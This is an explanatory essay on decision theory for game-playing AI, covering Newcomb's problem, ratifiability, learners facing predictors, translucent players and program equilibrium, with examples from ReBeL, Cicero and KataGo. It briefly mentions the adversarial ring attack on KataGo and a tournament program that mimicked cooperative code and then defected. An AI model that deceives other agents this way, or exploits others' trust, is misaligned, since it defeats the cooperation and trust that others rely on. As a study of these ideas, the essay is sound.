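In the Stackelberg model, only one player can commit. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, warns that if several AI systems can commit, each may commit to an aggressive demand before learning what the others have done, hoping the others will give way. If the demands are incompatible, everyone may end up worse off.

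Publishing a program's code commits the program only to what the code does. If the searcher in Garrabrant's game runs an equilibrium search after looking at its card, a guesser with a copy of the code can work out that the searcher shows low cards, and the searcher loses an average of $0.50. To reduce this loss to $0.25, its designers would have to publish a program that compares whole policies, or one that never shows a card.

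## Is planning against predicted players a Newcomb problem?

The designers of a searcher for Garrabrant's card game should publish a program that never shows a card. That doesn't settle whether a searcher already holding a low card makes a mistake by showing it. Showing it saves money whatever the guesser believes, and the guesser has already worked out how the searcher makes decisions. Philosophers disagree in the same way about whether someone facing Newcomb's two boxes should take both.

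The case for calling this kind of planning a Newcomb problem has four premises:

1. The searcher compares its options while holding the other players' behavior fixed.
2. That behavior depends on the searcher's policy by some route other than seeing its action.
3. The dependence is strong enough to change which option is best.
4. A good planner should take the dependence into account.

Experiments can show whether a program holds its predictions fixed, whether its opponents respond to its policy, and whether ignoring that response lowers its score, but not whether a good planner should take this dependence into account. A two-boxer can agree that one-boxers end up richer and still deny having reasoned badly.

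### What the programs hold fixed

| Program | What it varies | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Moves for both sides | Its network's move probabilities and values |
| ReBeL | Both players' policies for every hand | The other side's current policy, within each round of updates |
| Ataraxos, in Stratego | The probabilities of its current moves | Its guess at the hidden pieces, and how both sides play afterwards |
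| SPARTA with one searcher, in Hanabi | Its current action | The blueprint that everyone follows afterwards |
| Cicero | Its own orders for this turn | The orders it predicts for the other six players |

All five hold something fixed at some stage, so the first premise is true of each of them. The others mostly fail.

An opponent may well have studied AlphaZero, but in chess and Go a complete search would already allow for the worst reply to every move. The attack on KataGo is a harder case, because the attackers trained their program against frozen copies of KataGo, so the program's policy depended on KataGo's. But that training ended before the match. KataGo lost because its prediction was wrong. With a correct prediction, it could have avoided the ring attack without calculating how a different policy of its own would have changed the attacker.

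In poker, ReBeL's designers assume that the opponent knows the program's policy, which satisfies the second premise. This dependence doesn't change which policy is best, because in a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium policy is also the best one to announce. In Stratego, which is also zero-sum, planning against a fixed prediction can give Ataraxos a policy that a prepared opponent exploits, but accounting for the opponent's preparation would move Ataraxos back towards equilibrium play.

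When only one Hanabi player searches, the partner follows the blueprint whatever the searcher does. When both run the same search, their departures from the blueprint are correlated, like the choices of identical twins. In the example with Ann and Ben, the best common policy is for each to depart a third of the time. If Ben discards unhinted cards that often, Ann scores 2 with a needed card whether she hints or not, so she has no reason to change her policy even if she treats his as fixed. With a shared score, a small change that helps when one copy makes it also helps when both do, so under the best common policy neither copy can improve the score by making a small change alone.

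That leaves games in which the players' interests partly conflict, such as Diplomacy. In its anonymous league games, Cicero barely affected what people expected of the other players. Brown recommended a more mixed policy for games in which people could recognize Cicero. Those people had learned about it by watching it play, and nobody has measured how many points a different policy would have gained. Of the games discussed so far in which a program plans by search, only Garrabrant's card game clearly satisfies the first three premises.

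### Two prisoners, two Newcomb problems

The philosopher David Lewis thought such situations were common. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he imagines two prisoners who can each take $1,000 or leave it. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000.

| | Your partner leaves the $1,000 | Your partner takes it |
|---|---|---|
| You leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
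| You take it | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the partner in the predictor's place. Lewis argues that the differences between the two problems don't matter. The prediction can come before, during or after your choice, as long as your choice can't affect it. A replica of you facing the same choice can even replace the prediction, and another person in the same position is a rough replica. The two theories already conflict when the replica makes the same choice as you only slightly more than half the time.

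Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners were, because taking it doesn't affect the partner's choice and always adds $1,000. He answered the objection that Newcomb's problem is too far-fetched to teach anything by saying that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life."

Two copies of a program are much more alike than two prisoners, and self-play runs such copies against each other millions of times. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the other copy does. A search that adjusts both policies using regret, as Libratus did, would therefore end with both copies defecting and earning 1 each, although they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

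### Ratifiability

A causal decision theorist can point out that each copy correctly expects the other to defect and does as well as it can given that. In any Nash equilibrium, every player predicts the others correctly and plays a causal best response.

Philosophers have a related test for a single decision-maker. A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take is a best action for someone who follows that policy. If you settle on taking one box, you expect the opaque box to be full, but then you would gain another $1,000 by taking both, so taking one box is not ratifiable. If you settle on taking both, you expect the opaque box to be empty, and taking both still gets you $1,000 instead of nothing, so taking both is ratifiable.

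Bell and colleagues show that in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees your policy and plays a best response, only a policy with the best guaranteed score can be ratifiable. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, for example, always playing paper fails because the opponent plays scissors, and you would then rather play rock. They also show that in a symmetric game against an opponent who uses the same policy as you, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium.

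When several policies are ratifiable, ratifiability doesn't always identify the best one. In one of their examples, two players who use the same policy each choose *a* or *b*. They get 2 points each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b* and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b* and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, but they give each player an average of 2, 1 and 0.67 points respectively.

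Causal theorists can also explain why a searcher shouldn't treat its own move as evidence about the opponent. DiGiovanni discusses someone whose face shows that they are thinking of cheating. Once they know they are thinking of it, actually cheating gives them no further evidence about what the other person has seen. Philosophers call this the tickle defense, and it applies well to a program that knows its own policy. In the slip-of-paper game, suppose the opponent knows that the searcher goes left one time in six. A random draw of left is then no evidence that the opponent has answered differently.

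But this argument takes the policy as given. It doesn't say how to choose one when the opponent's preparation depends on that choice.

### What learning from rewards leads to

Bell and colleagues studied how a program behaves when it learns in a world that responds to its policy. In their opening example, a company has its self-driving car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. Careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips, so the company makes all its cars drive carefully. Drivers then learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Trips take much longer than the experiment implied, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, but not the effect of being known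 to drive carefully.

Their learners are value-based, meaning they estimate what each action earns and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 points or nothing and the transparent one holds 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking only that box.

| Chance that the learner takes one box | One box earns | Both boxes earn | Average for the policy |
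|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Taking both boxes earns 5 more in every row, so the learner takes both more and more often. Its average earnings fall from 10 to 5 as it does so, although each of its comparisons is accurate.

Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner's policy is ratifiable if the learner settles on it, ends up choosing only the actions it rates highest, and accurately estimates the value of every action. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring early can still settle on one box by luck. If it never tries both again, it may never discover that taking both would pay more.

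Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to the city where he predicts you will be. You get 10 points if you avoid him and 0 if you don't. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, for an average of 5 points. But a learner that nearly always takes its favorite action can't do this. Whichever city it usually chooses, the other starts to look better, so it keeps switching.

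A softmax learner, which gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated value, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its exploration slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem in which a softmax learner moves away from the only ratifiable policy and almost surely never converges.

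In a third test, learners played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same move probabilities as their own. A win was worth 1 and a loss was worth -10. One type of learner kept switching its favorite move, in cycles that grew longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that it never settles but haven't proved it.

These theorems cover learners that store action values without a model of the game, so they don't apply directly to AlphaZero or ReBeL. Fictitious play, an old method in which each player repeatedly responds to the other's past moves, is a close parallel. Bell and colleagues note that it can converge only to a Nash equilibrium. It always converges in two-player zero-sum games but can cycle forever in others.

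A program that is told how the predictor works has a simple remedy, which is to score whole policies instead of actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes an agent that does this. The agent was given the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs, $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one. It took only the opaque box whenever the accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But the agent had nothing to learn in this test. The carmaker in the earlier example would have to learn how drivers respond to each style of driving, and it couldn't find out by trying the styles on alternate days.

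### Choosing what the predictor predicts

The argument for choosing a policy is that the predictor bases its prediction on the program, or on something that reveals how the program chooses, without seeing the act. To get a good prediction, a planner should therefore compare programs.

The argument doesn't need perfect copies. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. If the programmers copy whatever move they predict, the system averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 by defecting. At 80% accuracy the averages are 1.6 and 1.4. With these payoffs, defecting is better once accuracy falls below 75%.

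The main difficulty is specifying what else would change if a program gave a different output. Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to do this. The first uses a diagram in which a single algorithm determines both players' moves. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm in an opponent written in another programming language, and decide how to treat an opponent whose algorithm is only similar.

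The second attempt uses logical proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to it. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it finds no proof that any action earns 3, because the copies always choose the same action. It then finds a proof that cooperating earns 2, so it cooperates.

This procedure can recommend the wrong choice if someone uses it to evaluate another program. Suppose a program always chooses "low", which earns 1 point, when "medium" would earn 2 and "high" would earn 3. Since the program never chooses "medium", the statement "if it chooses medium, it gets 3" is true in formal logic, so the procedure may recommend "medium". The problem doesn't arise when the procedure evaluates itself, but Soares and Fallenstein say they know of no formal method suitable for general use.

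In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, in which the agent must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including any claim about what the opaque box contains.

Search programs can avoid this problem because their designers can specify how the other players respond. In a Stackelberg search, for example, the follower plays a best response to each policy the leader considers. The program can work without a theory of impossible suppositions, but its results are only as reliable as the response rule.

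### The engineer's question

Schwarz separates two questions that arguments about Newcomb's problem often combine. One is which choice is rational for someone in a given situation. The other is what an engineer should build if the agent will face many situations, including some that arise because of the kind of agent it is.

Schwarz's example is a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay $1, in a situation you are certain never to face again. Under functional decision theory, you should not pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz replies that you have already received one, so you should obviously pay. He grants that an engineer might want to build an agent that refuses, though this depends on the environment. If someone punished every agent that used functional decision theory, an engineer would be wise to build a different kind of agent.

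The engineer could also change what the agent wants. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two twins get 1 year each if both stay silent and 5 each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose each twin cares equally about both prison sentences. If the other is silent, staying silent means 2 years in total instead of 10. If the other confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is then never worse than confessing, so the twins can cooperate using ordinary causal reasoning. Similarly, a searcher would not show its card in Garrabrant's game if showing it carried an extra penalty of more than $1.

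Game-program designers are in the engineer's position, so they can agree about what to build without agreeing about Newcomb's problem. DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to taking one box, makes a similar point about AI systems. A causal reasoner that expects others to study it can commit to a policy in advance, because the commitment affects their predictions. It has no such reason to follow the policy where it never had a chance to influence anyone's prediction, although a policy-level theorist would follow it there too.

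### Hands the player doesn't hold

Planning for every possible hand, as DeepStack, Pluribus and ReBeL do, only partly resembles updateless choice. An updateless agent may accept a loss in one situation to gain more in another.

In the two-card betting game, the searcher makes no such sacrifice at equilibrium. Bluffing and checking with a low card both lose an average of $1, so a searcher that had seen its low card and maximized only its winnings with that card would have no reason to avoid bluffing. Regret-based search depends on this, because it scores each action with a given hand by what the action earns with that hand. Other hands affect the score only by changing how the opponent replies.

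The two methods disagree when the best overall plan is bad for the hand the player actually holds. In Garrabrant's game, an updateless agent with a low card keeps it hidden, while a search like ReBeL's reveals it.

Safe subgame solving comes closer to updateless choice. In Coin Toss, the blueprint implies that 60% of the coins the opponent plays are heads, so heads is the best guess. One safe method still guesses heads at most five eighths of the time, in case the opponent anticipated its guesses when choosing which coins to play.

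Brown and Sandholm set the limit because the 60% may be wrong. If both players follow an equilibrium, half the coins the opponent plays are heads, and the searcher's equilibrium guess is as good as any other for the coin on the table. The causal theorist then has no objection to that guess. An updateless agent might keep to its policy even when certain that 60% of the coins were heads, if the opponent had chosen which coins to play by predicting that policy.

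### Putting the dependence into the game

Many game theorists would say the puzzle arises because someone has left out part of the game. If opponents study a program before a match, the game begins when the program's designers choose it. If players remember betrayals, the game has more than one round. If players can't tell which kind of player they face, the model should include several types of player, as Cicero's does.

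Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, applies this approach to the two boxes and, starting from Lewis's argument, concludes that you should take one box if the problem repeats indefinitely and both if it happens only once. With Lewis's payoffs, suppose your partner leaves the $1,000 each round until you take yours, then takes it in every later round. Taking yours gains you $1,000 now and loses you $999,000 in each later round. You should leave it if every round has at least a one in a thousand chance of being followed by another.

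This approach fits the tests of game programs well. Pim Niemeijer learned about Ataraxos from earlier games, the attackers trained against copies of KataGo, and people recognized Cicero from its behavior. In each case, the program's policy affected what its opponents did through ordinary cause and effect.

It fits less well when the other players don't reason as game theory assumes. Bell and colleagues point out that drivers probably don't calculate a best response to a self-driving car. Drivers work with a simplified picture of how the car drives, and most people don't reason carefully about rare disasters such as crashes. A model that records how people respond to each policy may predict them better than one that treats them as rational players.

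### Opponents as part of nature

An exchange in *Management Science* concerned where a player's predictions should come from. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) proposed applying the subjective view of probability to games. A player treats the others as part of nature, estimating how likely they are to take each action as it would estimate the weather, and chooses the action with the highest expected score. On this view, it matters little whether a game is zero-sum or how many people play, but whether they play once or repeatedly matters more than it does in conventional game theory.

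Harsanyi (1982) replied that this throws away important information, because the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even when they aren't fully rational, game theory can help a player form reasonable expectations about the others.

In the slip-of-paper game, suppose past records show opponents going up half the time. A player following Kadane and Larkey might accept that estimate and go left, expecting 3.5 points. A player following Harsanyi might instead ask what this opponent expects. If the opponent is rational and expects the player to go left, it goes down and the player gets 1 point. Programs that compute a best response to an opponent model take Kadane and Larkey's approach, and equilibrium search takes Harsanyi's. Restricted Nash response combines the two.

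Neither Kadane and Larkey's position nor Harsanyi's requires taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Even if Kadane and Larkey's player were certain that the opponent had prepared for it, it would hold that belief fixed while comparing its moves, as would a player at Harsanyi's equilibrium. The two sides disagree about what to predict, whereas Newcomb's problem is about what to do when the prediction is already correct.

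Repeated play can sometimes bring the two approaches together. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) cites a well-known result that play in an infinitely repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player chooses optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs give some probability to the policies the others actually use. The condition is hard to meet because each player's list of possible opponents has to include players who are reasoning about it in the same way. The paper constructs such a list using reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device.

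### Translucent players

Some game theorists have changed the definition of a rational choice instead of adding moves to the game. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, consider two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a small reward *r*, and being sued costs a large amount *p*. Normally both firms sue. But each has to discuss its plan with its board, and the plan leaks with probability ε. If each firm believes the other would respond to a leaked plan to sue by suing as well, neither sues as long as *p*ε is greater than *r*. With a reward of $1 million and a cost of $20 million, a leak probability above 5% is enough.

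In ordinary game theory, a player compares its options using one set of beliefs about the other players. A translucent player has a separate set for each option, describing what the others would do if it switched to that option, so its predictions are responsive. Far fewer choices are irrational for such a player. Halpern and Pass show that a choice is certain to be irrational only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore be rational, because its best result, mutual cooperation, is better than the worst result of defecting, mutual defection.

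They considered adding the leaks to the game as moves but found this awkward. A firm that hears a leak may change its plan, and the new plan may leak too, so the sequence of leaks and responses has no natural end. It is also unclear what a firm "intends" if it can still change its mind.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Suppose that cooperating costs you *c* and gives the other player *b*. You believe the other player will cooperate with probability β, but that if you decide to defect, they will notice with probability α and defect too. Cooperating is then worth β*b* − *c* on average and defecting is worth (1 − α)β*b*, so cooperating is better if αβ*b* is greater than *c*. For example, if it costs you 1 to give the other player 3, and you think they are 80% likely to cooperate, cooperating is better if you think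 the chance of being noticed is above about 42%.

In many such experiments, the players are anonymous and use computers, so they can't tell what the others are planning. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life, where others often can tell what they are planning. They concede that these beliefs are arguably wrong in the laboratory. Their account explains why people cooperate, but it doesn't show that cooperating is rational for someone with accurate beliefs.

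Translucency doesn't by itself settle the dispute between causal and policy-level theorists. A leaked plan has ordinary effects, so a causal theorist can accept the firms' reasoning. But the model's formal definition of rationality allows any beliefs about what would happen if a player switched. A player may even believe that an identical twin would switch too, which causal theorists would reject.

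### Programs that read each other

In program equilibrium, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before acting, so the players are completely transparent to each other. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Caspar Oesterheld, one of Bell's coauthors, explained the idea in a 2026 interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. In his example, each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. Without programs, both take the $1. If both submit a program like CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both receive $3.

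Programs that check for only a partial match are easier to fool. Filan recalled a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a particular piece of text. Oesterheld recalled that the winner of an earlier tournament included the words other programs checked for and defected anyway.

When programs can read each other's code, many other outcomes also become stable. Halpern and Pass cite proofs that program equilibria can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In Oesterheld's game, both players taking $1 is still an equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

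DiGiovanni argues that causal decision theorists can use such programs without changing their theory. The other program reads the code they submit, so that code causes it to give $3, which makes giving up the $1 worthwhile.

This works only if the submitted program follows its rule without recalculating what each action would earn, as the program that checks for identical code does. Suppose both players instead submit a program that reads the other's code and then chooses the action that would cause the higher payoff. Its action can't affect what the other program has already read, so taking the $1 always comes out ahead. Both programs take it, and each player gets $1 instead of $3.
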